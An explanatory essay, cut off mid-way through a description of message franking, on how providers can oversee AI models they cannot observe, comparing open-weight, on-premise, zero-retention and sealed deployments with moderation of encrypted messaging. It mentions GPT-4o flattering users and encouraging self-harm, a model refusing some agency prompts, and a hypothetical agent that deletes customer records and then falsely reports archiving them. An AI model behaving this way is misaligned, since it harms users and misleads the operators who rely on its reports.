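# Overseeing AI that its provider cannot observe: lessons from encrypted messaging

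## What a provider cannot see, and why it matters

Most people who use an AI model reach it over the internet. Their questions go to servers that the model's provider (the organisation that makes it) runs or rents, the model answers there, and the provider can read both sides of the exchange. Some AI systems instead run on a laptop with no link to the provider, inside a government's closed network, or in protected hardware that hides each conversation from the hosting company. In such a private deployment, the provider receives no readable record of the conversation, so it can learn about abuse and malfunction only in other ways, if at all.

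Messaging companies faced a similar problem earlier. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Each device holds a secret key that never leaves it, and the sender's device scrambles the message so that only the recipient's key can restore it. Signal's designers built their app on this principle, and WhatsApp extended it to all its users in 2016. Such a service may still know which accounts exist and when they are active, but it cannot search messages for fraud, threats or images of child abuse. Companies have responded with measures such as user reports and limits on forwarding. Governments, companies and cryptographers have fought over checking messages on the user's own device.

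### What providers do with traffic they can read

A provider that hosts its own model uses its view of the traffic mainly to catch abuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that hosting lets a provider check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. In practice, enforcement means refusing requests and suspending accounts. Hosting also lets a provider fix faults for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version.

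Providers also study use in aggregate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool for this called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups drawn from too few accounts or conversations, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. A last automated pass deletes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the groups but never the raw text. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no group containing private data. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

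Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to game search engines. No single conversation would have revealed this abuse. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups with too few users, so an analyst may never see that one person is asking about something dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Clio also needs access to the conversations themselves. Its published results exclude all business customers, including those whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep records.

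A provider sees only part of how even its hosted models are used. A company may build a product on a hosted model and pass along bare requests, from which the provider can learn little about who is asking or what happens to the answer. Private deployment should therefore be compared with imperfect oversight.

### Four ways to lose the view

How much a provider can see varies by setting, and so does what it can do. A provider may lose the ability to see how people use a model, to intervene while they use it, to trace an incident to its source, or to recall the model afterwards.

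| Setting | Seeing | Intervening | Tracing | Recalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Closed model on a customer's network | Lost to the provider, though the customer can keep logs | Lost | Only with the customer's help | Only with the customer's help |
| Hosted model, no records kept | Live only, apart from flagged exchanges | Kept | Flagged exchanges only | Kept |
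| Sealed inference | Lost | Only through automatic checks inside the sealed system | Lost or much reduced | Kept |

**Downloaded open weights.** Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's operator is whoever runs it on machines they control, which may be a company, a government or one person. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They contrast it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b from people who already have a copy. A provider can publish filters alongside the weights, but an operator can leave them switched off.

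Licence terms do little to make up for what a provider cannot see. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A provider can keep a model's weights from the public but give a customer a working copy to run on its own network. The best-documented case came out of a lawsuit over Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work. The U.S. Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used it since March 2025. Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing in part that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that once the department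 or its contractor has installed the model, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot view the department's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before they approve it.

Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's terms forbid mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the court called those terms "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it was powerless, since its defence depended on it, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had such control and backed away from claiming that it did. The legal outcome is less settled. According to the Civil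 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in a parallel case on 25 September 2026, holding that the Secretary of War had stayed within his authority.

Unlike in an open release, the provider here knows who the customer is, and a record of each prompt can exist, though it belongs to the customer.

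**Hosted access with no records kept.** Some business customers use a provider's servers under a contract that the provider will not store what they send. Under Anthropic's version, called "zero data retention", the company does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer, according to its *API and data retention*. The model still runs on hardware that Anthropic controls or rents, so automatic classifiers can examine each request as it passes, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its rules. If a classifier flags a session, the company may keep the full text for up to two years. But an investigator who learns in June of an attack in May will find only what the classifiers flagged at the time, and misuse spread slowly over many harmless-looking requests leaves little evidence.

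Providers disagree with their customers over whether that loss is acceptable for the strongest models. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, under the policy in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Businesses objected. Less than three months later, CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) that the company had dropped the requirement, and that OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining prompts. In November, though, Anthropic's documentation still listed those models as requiring 30 days' retention unless the company expressly authorised otherwise, so an exemption seems to depend on Anthropic's approval.

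**Sealed inference.** In the last setting, the model runs in a data centre on protected hardware designed to stop even the hosting company from reading the conversation. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone alone. Meta followed in 2025 with one for WhatsApp, so that people could have a model summarise their encrypted messages without Meta reading them. The host still chooses which model runs and can replace it quickly. But it cannot read a suspicious exchange, and Apple also designed its system to make requests hard to connect to particular users, which removes most ways of tracing such an exchange.

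### Misuse and misbehaviour

Two kinds of harm can go unseen in these settings. Misuse is harm that a person intends to do with an AI system. The search-engine spammers are a mild example. A much worse one is the creation of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Misbehaviour is harmful conduct by the system that its operator did not want, such as GPT-4o encouraging self-harm or an agent deleting files it was not asked to touch.

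Misuse of a model and misbehavior by the model give the operator opposite motives. An operator who misuses a model wants to hide it and will switch off any monitor they can, while one whose model misbehaves is usually the first person harmed and wants to know. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The fault was small and nobody had a reason to hide it. Once Anthropic learned of it, the company worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve it. A measure that relies on the operator's cooperation can work well for faults like this one but be nearly useless against a determined criminal.

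The rule has exceptions. A company may conceal a malfunction that exposes it to a lawsuit, or it may be eager to catch misuse by one of its own employees. People can also disagree about what counts as misuse. For example, the Department of War wanted its contract to permit the surveillance and weapons uses that Anthropic forbids, wherever they were lawful.

An operator can also cause misbehaviour unintentionally by modifying the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. The provider never sees the altered model, and the operator may not think to test it again.

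### What practitioners and open-weight developers report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the difficulties described by people who monitor AI systems. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. The workshops brought in 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into themes. This method can identify the problems practitioners raise, but not how common those problems are or how much harm goes unnoticed because of them. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, before the current generation of models.

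Participants described a lack of visibility at every link of the supply chain. A model's developer often does not know how people use it unless the company deploying it monitors that use and reports back. That company may be unable to do so because its logs contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, or because it has promised its customers confidentiality. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and noted that firms have few incentives to report incidents. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

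Rao and colleagues also list monitoring itself as a possible threat to privacy and security. One participant asked how anyone could monitor a system on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Others wanted to review logs for reliability without exposing the people in them. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents showing that the timestamps and activity details an incident report might contain could let an outsider work out who the user was. The details that would help a provider trace a fault are often the same ones that identify someone.

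Tse and colleagues' framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It lists "loss of visibility for developers" first among the misuse risks of an open release, an admission that carries some weight because Z.AI's business includes such releases. Tse and colleagues write that, after release, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Developers also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as a host can. A corrected open-weight model helps only the operators who choose to install it, and by then a flaw in a popular model may be in many products.

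Under the framework, a developer should treat a given level of dangerous capability as more serious in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, and do most of its safety work before release, because it can do so little afterwards. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Such groups can, however, strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The framework leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. It therefore covers misuse more fully than other kinds of misbehaviour.

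### How to judge a substitute for direct observation

Any measure meant to make up for what a provider cannot see can be judged first by its coverage, the share of relevant content or incidents it finds. Coverage is hard to measure in private settings because it requires knowing how many incidents happened, including those nobody found. A service that receives 10,000 reports of abuse may be learning of nearly all the abuse or almost none. Researchers work around this by planting known cases, as the Clio team did with synthetic conversations, or by studying a setting where they can see everything and assuming that the private one resembles it.

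Speed is how soon after an incident someone who can act learns of it. A live classifier takes seconds, while a complaint that passes from a user through a company to the model's provider may take weeks. How much speed matters depends on what the provider can still do. A quick warning can lead to a same-day repair if the model is hosted, but only to advice if it is open-weight.

False alarms are harmless cases that a measure flags as harmful, and they can outnumber correct flags when real harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier catches 90% of the abusive ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 are abusive, and the classifier flags 90 of them along with 9,999 innocent ones. Although the classifier sounds accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct, and somebody must read the flagged conversations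 to find out which are abusive.

The loss of privacy comes from that reading, so each measure should be judged by who learns what about whom, and who agreed to it. With Clio, Anthropic's analysts learn about broad groups of users, under a privacy policy those users accepted. With Claude Gov, Anthropic learns nothing about the department's staff from the risk scores. When a session under zero data retention is flagged, Anthropic has the full text for up to two years. The business that signed the contract agreed to that, but the text may be about its patients, clients or employees, who were never asked.

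## What must be true for a lesson from messaging to apply to AI

The argument for applying measures from encrypted messaging to AI is an analogy in which each step is partly true, and which measures can carry over depends on where the steps fail. The first step is that some measures reduced harm even though messaging services could not read the messages. The second is that AI providers are in the same position when their models run privately. The last is that the same measures should therefore work for AI.

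### The analogy, step by step

Encrypted messaging services cannot read the content of messages, but *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) notes that widely used ones know who is writing to whom. The provider also writes the app in which people type and read, so its software runs on both the sender's and the recipient's phones.

Evidence that a measure reduced one kind of harm may not apply to another. Scheffler and Mayer examined 119 works on moderating encrypted content and found that the method varied with the purpose. Of the works on misinformation, 71% relied on user reports, while 58% of those on malicious links and software used exact matching against a list of known items. Scheffler and Mayer knew of no quantitative research comparing how well the methods work against different harms in encrypted settings. Even within messaging, a measure's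 success against rumours is therefore weak evidence that it would work against fraud.

The weakest step is the claim that AI providers are in the same position as messaging services. Neither can read users' conversations, but a private message has a sender and at least one recipient, while a conversation with a model usually involves only one person. Messages also pass through the service's servers, whereas a downloaded model may never contact its provider again. With Ollama, a popular free program for running models, the model and all the data stay on the machine that hosts them, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026).

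The harm differs too. In messaging, the message itself is often harmful, as with a threat or an illegal image. A model's answer may be harmless until someone uses it elsewhere, and an AI agent can do damage that nobody intended. Sealed inference is closest to messaging, because the provider still runs the service and usually writes the app.

So the conclusion does not follow for messaging measures as a group, but it can still hold for a particular measure if whatever made that measure work in messaging is also present in the AI setting.

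### Four conditions behind the messaging measures

Encryption hides a message from the service but not from its recipient. Mayer (2019), in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, points out that a recipient can pass a harmful message on to the service. The harder technical problem is proving that the named sender sent it. A tipline, an account where people can forward suspect content for checking, also depends on recipients. User reports and tiplines both need **someone other than the wrongdoer who sees the content and may report it**.

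If the sender and recipient are working together, no such person exists. Scheffler and Mayer explain that two determined people can agree on their own secret key and encrypt their messages a second time inside the app. A detector that could read these messages could break encryption generally. Much of the research on inspecting encrypted traffic in company networks avoids this problem by assuming that one end is honest.

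Forwarding limits barely affect someone who passes a message to two friends, but they can slow a rumour that needs thousands of forwards to spread. Some proposals against spam work similarly, by charging the sender a little money or requiring a little computation for each message. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone who sends 50 messages a day would pay five cents, while a spammer who sends a million would pay $1,000. Scheffler and Mayer found such proposals only in work on spam, and expect them to be unsuitable for most other problems. Both kinds of measure work only if **the harm needs copying or repetition that the provider can slow**. They do little to prevent a threat, which can do harm as a single message.

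Mayer sketches a design for on-device matching in which the service's app includes a list of perceptual hashes, short fingerprints of known harmful images that stay nearly the same when someone resizes the image. The app computes a fingerprint for each image the user sends or receives, compares it with the list, and reports a likely match to the service. In another version, a classifier replaces the list. Both versions require **the provider to control the software on the user's device**. A forwarding limit usually requires this too, because only the app can tell that an encrypted message is a copy. Anyone who can run an altered app can remove either measure.

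Automatic checks also work only when **the provider can list or describe the content beforehand**. A list catches only what somebody has already identified, and a classifier needs enough labelled examples to learn from. Rules, as Scheffler and Mayer observe, require a fairly concise description of what the service forbids, and people evade word filters by misspelling words.

No measure needs all four conditions. Reports mainly need a witness, forwarding limits need copying and a controlled app, and on-device matching needs a controlled app and a description. One measure may therefore still be useful in a setting that meets only one of the conditions.

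The measures also differ in how much they reduce privacy. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a U.S. nonprofit, assessed proposals for detecting unwanted content in encrypted services. It concluded that user reports and the analysis of metadata (facts about a message other than its content, such as when someone sent it) are the most likely to preserve the guarantees of encryption, and that other techniques undermine them.

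### Four test cases

Consider a false rumour that passes from one family group to another in an encrypted messaging app. Compare it with three cases involving AI:

- A fraudster working alone uses a downloaded model to write messages for a romance scam.
- A company runs an AI agent on its own servers, and the agent deletes customer records and then reports that it archived them.
- A distressed person asks a chatbot for advice in a sealed chat, and the answers make things worse.

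| Case | Does someone else see it who may report it? | Does the harm need copying or repetition? | Does the provider control the software on the device? | Can the provider describe it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour in family groups | Yes, every recipient | Yes | Yes | Only after someone has checked the rumour |
| Fraudster with a downloaded model | No; victims see only the finished messages | Finding victims often does, but using the model does not | No | Typical scams, yes, but the provider has nowhere to apply the description |
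| Company's self-hosted agent | Yes, the operator | No; one deletion is enough | No, but the operator does | Deletions, yes; a false report shows only in comparison with other records |
| Distressed person in a sealed chat | Rarely | It may build up over a long chat, but nobody has to copy anything | Usually | Some warning signs, but not bad advice in general |

The rumour meets the conditions best, though not perfectly. Most of the relatives who receive it may believe it, so a report depends on at least one of them doubting it.

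The fraudster's case does not meet most of the conditions. Nobody else is present while the model writes, and only the fraudster could report the conversation and would suffer for doing so. This is worse than a sender and recipient working together, because one person controls both ends of the conversation. The fraudster can also remove any check in the software.

The fraudster copies and repeats messages only later, when looking for victims. These messages go through email, phone networks and messaging apps, where limits and reports still apply. A victim's report may get the fraudster's account closed, but the victim has seen only the message, not the model that wrote it, so the model's provider will probably learn nothing.

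In the company's case, the provider sees just as little, but the operator has lost its own records and is willing to monitor the agent. It owns the servers and can read the logs and the database. It also controls the software around the agent, so it can add checks that the provider cannot.

The privacy objection is weaker here as well. Scheffler and Mayer found that 98% of designs for inspecting encrypted traffic, mostly meant for company networks, would disclose flagged content to a third party. Among the other systems they could classify, 88% would disclose nothing. They think one reason is that people often expect to be monitored at work. The logs may still contain personal details of customers, who don't expect to be monitored.

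An operator who relies on the agent's false report will believe that the records are safe. To learn that they are not, the operator needs evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as the database's own log of deletions, and a person or program to compare it with the report.

A company that is willing to monitor its AI agent may still be unwilling to report what it finds. If it keeps quiet for fear of a lawsuit, the same model can make the same mistake at another company. If managers had told the agent to destroy evidence, the company would hold the same logs but have a strong reason to hide them. Whether an operator is an ally or an adversary depends on what went wrong, so a provider cannot sort its customers in advance.

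In the case of the distressed person, the provider usually writes the app and chooses the model, so it has the control that it lacks in the other two AI cases. But it lacks a witness who would report harm. Someone who receives a threat generally recognizes it, while a person in distress may trust bad advice and see nothing to report. Relatives may find out only afterwards. A provider can describe some warning signs beforehand, such as talk of suicide, but whether a particular answer did harm often depends on the person and the rest of the conversation. Reading the conversation would also intrude more in this case than in the other three.

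### Who controls an open-weight model in practice

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a messaging company keeps control that an AI provider loses once people have downloaded a model's weights. The messaging company cannot see messages, but it still runs the app, the servers and the accounts, so it can change the app for everyone and shut out a user who breaks the rules.

Kamara and colleagues divide moderation into six phases: defining what is forbidden, detecting it, evaluating it, enforcing the rule, hearing appeals and educating users. Encryption mainly obstructs detection, while openly releasing a model's weights also prevents the provider from enforcing its rules. Even with a perfect report of misuse, the provider could not suspend an account or switch off the model. If that is right, many of the lessons from messaging apply to sealed chats but very few to downloaded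 weights.

The reply is that few people handle raw weights. Most use a hosting company, a packaged app or its default settings, and somebody controls each of these. The strength of the reply depends on how people get access to open-weight models, and the evidence on that is patchy.

**Hosted use.** Much of the use takes place on hosting companies' servers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) work for AI Ping, a service that measures hosted models and routes requests to them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, they studied requests the service handled. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed in the last quarter of 2025, 24 offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

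Open models have quickly gained ground on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research in which closed models processed roughly 80% of the marketplace's text between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading U.S. laboratories had 23% of the traffic. The two figures count different groups of closed models, so the true fall is probably smaller than they suggest. But each request to an open model in those figures went to a host, which could have screened it unless it had promised not to or had built its system so that it could not read requests.

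These figures leave out every model that runs on its user's own machine. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, criticizes the OpenRouter data for this omission and notes that developers design models with fewer than 15 billion parameters to run on ordinary hardware. The data can therefore show that hosted use of open weights is large, but not that it exceeds local use.

Download counts do not settle the question either. Among models that state their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm. Many of the smallest models sort or index text and cannot hold a useful conversation. A hosting company may serve thousands of people from one download of a large model.

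The difficulties developers have with open models suggest why many would let someone else run them. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. While 79% used open models, only 51% of those users had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers commonly complained about deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, much of which a hosting company takes over. SlashData did not report how many developers ran the models themselves.

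Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves, though this is an analyst's hypothesis. However, *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) gives privacy as a reason for organisations to run their own models, and names limited memory on graphics processors as a key barrier.

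**Local use.** Even people who run models on their own machines often depend on a few intermediaries. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines llama.cpp, the free software that packaged programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on. In February 2026 its core team joined Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for finding and downloading models. Llama.cpp can load models directly from that site, and Hugging Face staff helped write the tools that convert models into a form llama.cpp can run. The company therefore influences which models people find and which ones run easily.

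Default settings can matter a lot at this level. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found Ollama servers exposed to the internet at 152,137 addresses over 365 days. The addresses changed often, so the number of separate servers was probably smaller. The paper concluded that safer defaults, and alerts from the companies whose networks host the servers, would probably do more good than fixing servers one by one.

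The organisations that make the models have little of this control. Lee, Li and Widder found that, across 69 model families in llama.cpp, the models' owners had contributed 6.7% of the accepted code changes related to their models, and the median owner had contributed none. A safer default would therefore have to come from Hugging Face, Ollama or a hosting company, and a model maker such as DeepSeek could do little more than request one.

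A default also affects only the users who keep it. Llama.cpp's licence lets anyone publish a version with a check removed, and some users would welcome one. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions up to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum about running models locally. Members valued privacy, reliability and the chance to escape restrictions on what a model will say. Tse and colleagues observe that even ordinary users, who never modify a model's weights, can use published tricks and ready-made tools for bypassing its safeguards.

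The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for people like the company's staff, who want their agent to work properly and have no reason to look for a version without checks. It is weaker for the fraudster, who has a reason to look and needs to find only one such version.

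## User reports and tiplines in encrypted messaging

The recipient of an encrypted message can show it to an outsider through an in-app report or a tipline. An in-app report goes to the messaging company, which can warn or ban the sender. A tipline usually belongs to a fact-checking organisation, and people use it to find out whether something they received is true. The fact-checker has no power over the sender or the message and can only answer the person who asked.

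### How a tipline turns one check into many answers

A user who doubts a message forwards it to the tipline's number. Software compares the item with everything the tipline has already received. It looks for near-duplicates as well as exact copies, because people crop pictures and reword or translate texts. If a fact-checker has already dealt with the claim, the user gets the stored answer immediately. Otherwise, a fact-checker decides whether the item makes a claim that evidence could settle, looks for that evidence in places such as government websites, and writes a verdict. The tipline sends the verdict to the user and keeps it for the next person who asks.

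Without stored answers, a tipline's work grows with the number of people asking. During Brazil's 2018 election, Comprova, a project of 24 newsrooms, received more than 105,000 claims in about three months, according to BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp's New Tip Line Is Apparently "Not A Helpline" For Fake News* (April 2019). Many people sent the same real photo of a ballot box in the back of a truck, with a caption wrongly suggesting fraud, and Comprova had to reply to each of them separately. Claire Wardle, who helped oversee the project, called the process "labor-intensive" and said she would rather have sent everyone a daily list of debunked claims.

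### What one tipline caught in the 2019 Indian election

In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) give the fullest measurement of a tipline's coverage. They studied Checkpoint, a WhatsApp tipline that the Indian company Proto ran around India's 2019 general election, using software from Meedan, a technology nonprofit. People sent it 157,995 messages between 1 March and 30 June. Removing exact copies left 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

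To find out how much of the material circulating on WhatsApp Checkpoint had received, the researchers needed a sample that did not depend on tips. They used about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images collected over the same months from more than 5,000 public groups about Indian politics. Public here means that a group's organisers share the joining link openly.

The researchers matched images with a perceptual hash, a fingerprint computed from an image's appearance, and counted two images as the same when their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 places. To match texts in English, Hindi and five other Indian languages, they used a language model that converts a message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted two texts as the same claim if their lists scored at least 0.9 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Text matching was less reliable than image matching.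 In an earlier test on similar data, the model scored 0.73 on a scale that penalises both missed and false matches, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on English and Hindi, which made up 82% of the messages.

Much of what the tipline received contained no checkable claim. A journalist with fact-checking experience reviewed the 559 groups of texts that contained at least five different wordings, and found a checkable claim in 46% of them. Most of the others were advertising, spam or messages addressed to the tipline itself, including reminders from users still waiting for an answer. The claim in the largest election-related group was that anyone missing from the electoral roll could demand a "challenge vote". Checkpoint received it 2,121 times, in five languages.

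The tipline had received 67% of the images that people shared more than 100 times in the public groups, and 23% of the texts shared that often. Fact-checkers who relied on other signals had covered even less of the popular text. Only 12 of 119 popular groups of texts, or 10%, matched a claim in a published fact-check or a tweet linked to one.

About half of the images that appeared in both the Checkpoint tipline and the public groups reached the groups first. Among the most-shared tenth of these images, however, about 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these popular images had circulated between individuals and in small private groups before they appeared in the large public ones.

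### How much sharing an answer could prevent

Kazemi and colleagues then counted how often people shared an item in the public groups before and after someone first sent it to the tipline. 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares came afterwards. The preprint *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) says those later shares "could have been prevented" if there had been a way to flag the images and stop their spread. The published version drops that sentence and instead proposes that matching software on people's phones could identify up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation, if fact-checkers chose the right items and worked quickly.

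Both percentages are upper bounds on what the tipline could have prevented. The count starts when a tip arrives, but nobody can act on the tip until a fact-checker has an answer. The item may also turn out to be true, and the data did not include fact-checkers' verdicts. Even when a claim is false, only the people who asked the tipline receive the answer, and everyone else can go on sharing it. Finally, the calculation includes only items that appeared both in the groups and on the tipline. It omits the 77% of popular texts that never reached Checkpoint, so the preventable part of all sharing was even smaller.

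The 38.9% is also lower than the timing figures would suggest. About half the images, and most of the very popular ones, reached the tipline before any of the groups, so all their shares in the groups came after submission. If both calculations cover the same images, those that reached the groups first must account for most of the sharing. A tipline can therefore receive most popular images before they reach the groups, even if most of the sharing happens before submission.

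*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) analyses 580 text claims that 451 users sent between March and May 2021 to tiplines run by a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations. Fact-checks were published an average of 2.92 days after a claim was first submitted, and about 94% of claims took no more than four days. On Checkpoint two years earlier, half of all submissions of a typical claim had arrived within about five hours. If the two elections were similar in this respect, most people who asked about a claim in 2021 did so before its fact-check was published.

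Shahi and Hale found that fact-checkers gave no clear verdict on 384 of the 580 claims (66%), using ratings such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" or "please send more". They rated 138 claims false or partially false and 58 true, so about 30% of the claims with a clear verdict were true. Some users had misunderstood what the tipline was for. One asked for the capital of India, and another wrote only that the matter was serious and asked for somebody to talk to them. The sample contains only tips that fact-checkers processed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people never got a reply.

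Just after Checkpoint launched, BuzzFeed News reporters sent it two links, three texts and three images about Indian politics. More than 24 hours later, they had received no verdict on any of them. After they asked why, Proto published a page explaining that the tipline was "not a helpline" and existed mainly to gather data for research, although WhatsApp had told users that fact-checkers would reply to say whether a rumour was true or false. Eight tips in the first days of a project are weak evidence of its later response rate, but Proto expected far more submissions than it could answer. Checkpoint was therefore better at showing researchers what was circulating than at helping the people who wrote to it. This doesn't affect the 67%, which measures what the tipline received.

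Comparison with the public groups also gives only a partial measure of the tipline's coverage, because most WhatsApp conversations are private. Three quarters of the distinct images sent to Checkpoint matched nothing in the public groups. This suggests that a lot of material circulated elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of it the tipline missed. Coverage could be lower in family chats, where few people may have heard of the tipline. Proto advertised it in the press and on Facebook but not inside WhatsApp. Coverage could also be lower outside an election.

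Three of the Checkpoint study's five authors worked for Meedan, which had an interest in finding that tiplines are useful. Scott Hale, who co-wrote both Indian studies, is Meedan's director of research. He and Shahi declare the connection and state that Meedan's research team chooses its questions and methods independently. The Checkpoint study took its comparison data from earlier academic work rather than from Meedan, and it reports the weak result for texts as well as the strong one for images. Meedan's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the optimistic reading of the 38.9% than to doubt the count itself.

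### Whether fact-checks sent over WhatsApp change beliefs

Even a timely answer has no effect unless the recipient believes it. Researchers have tested whether people believe corrections sent over WhatsApp, though the trials described here did not test a tipline.

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) studied COVID-19 messages that a trusted source sent to its WhatsApp subscribers in Zimbabwe. In a survey of 864 people, the messages raised scores on factual questions by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The share of people breaking lockdown rules fell by 30 percentage points. The researchers measured this with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. The method encourages honesty but usually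 gives imprecise estimates, and Bowles and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

A longer trial in South Africa found smaller effects. For six months, Africa Check, a fact-checking nonprofit, sent randomly chosen participants three fact-checks every two weeks, while a control group received none. Some recipients got a one-sentence summary of each fact-check with a link, and others got a podcast. Researchers also offered most recipients extra money for correct answers in monthly quizzes about the fact-checks.

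Participants who received the quiz incentive became slightly better at telling true news stories from false ones that Africa Check had not covered. The gain was 0.06 standard deviations, or about two percentiles for an average person. Their scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations. Participants who received the fact-checks without the incentive showed little improvement in telling true stories from false ones. The trial did not change where people got their news or how often they tried to verify it. Only about half of those who enrolled completed the final survey, although dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups.

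The trial's results are somewhat encouraging for tiplines, because the short texts, which a fact-checker can write quickly, worked at least as well as the podcasts. People who write to a tipline also already want an answer, so they may read it without being paid. But they differ from the average recipient of a rumour, who never asks a tipline about it.

A tipline's answer reaches people who never asked for it only if someone shares it in the group where the rumour appeared. Chowdhury (2020) reported in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?* that corrections from other WhatsApp users lowered belief in rumours in an Indian experiment by Badrinathan, Chauchard and Flynn. Shahi and Hale cite other research in which people often passed on a debunking that came from someone close to them. The Indian tipline studies did not record how often users passed on the answers they received.

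### How a service can trust a report

When a recipient reports a message in the app, the recipient's phone has already decrypted it, so the app can send a copy to the service, where a moderator decides what to do about the sender. Services differ in how much they collect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*, found that WhatsApp passed on the last five messages from the conversation with the reported account, while Facebook Messenger passed on the last 30. Signal did not show its moderators the reported message.

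An encrypted service has no readable copy to compare with the report. A malicious user could therefore invent a threat and attribute it to someone else. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking, which lets the service confirm what the sender wrote without having been able to read it beforehand. It works as follows, with some details left out:

1. The sender's phone generates a random key and uses it to compute a short code from the message. The code reveals nothing about the message, but nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits it.
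2. The phone encrypts the message together with the random key, and attaches the code outside the encryption, where the service can see it.
3. The service stamps the code, using a secret key of its own, and forwards everything to the recipient.
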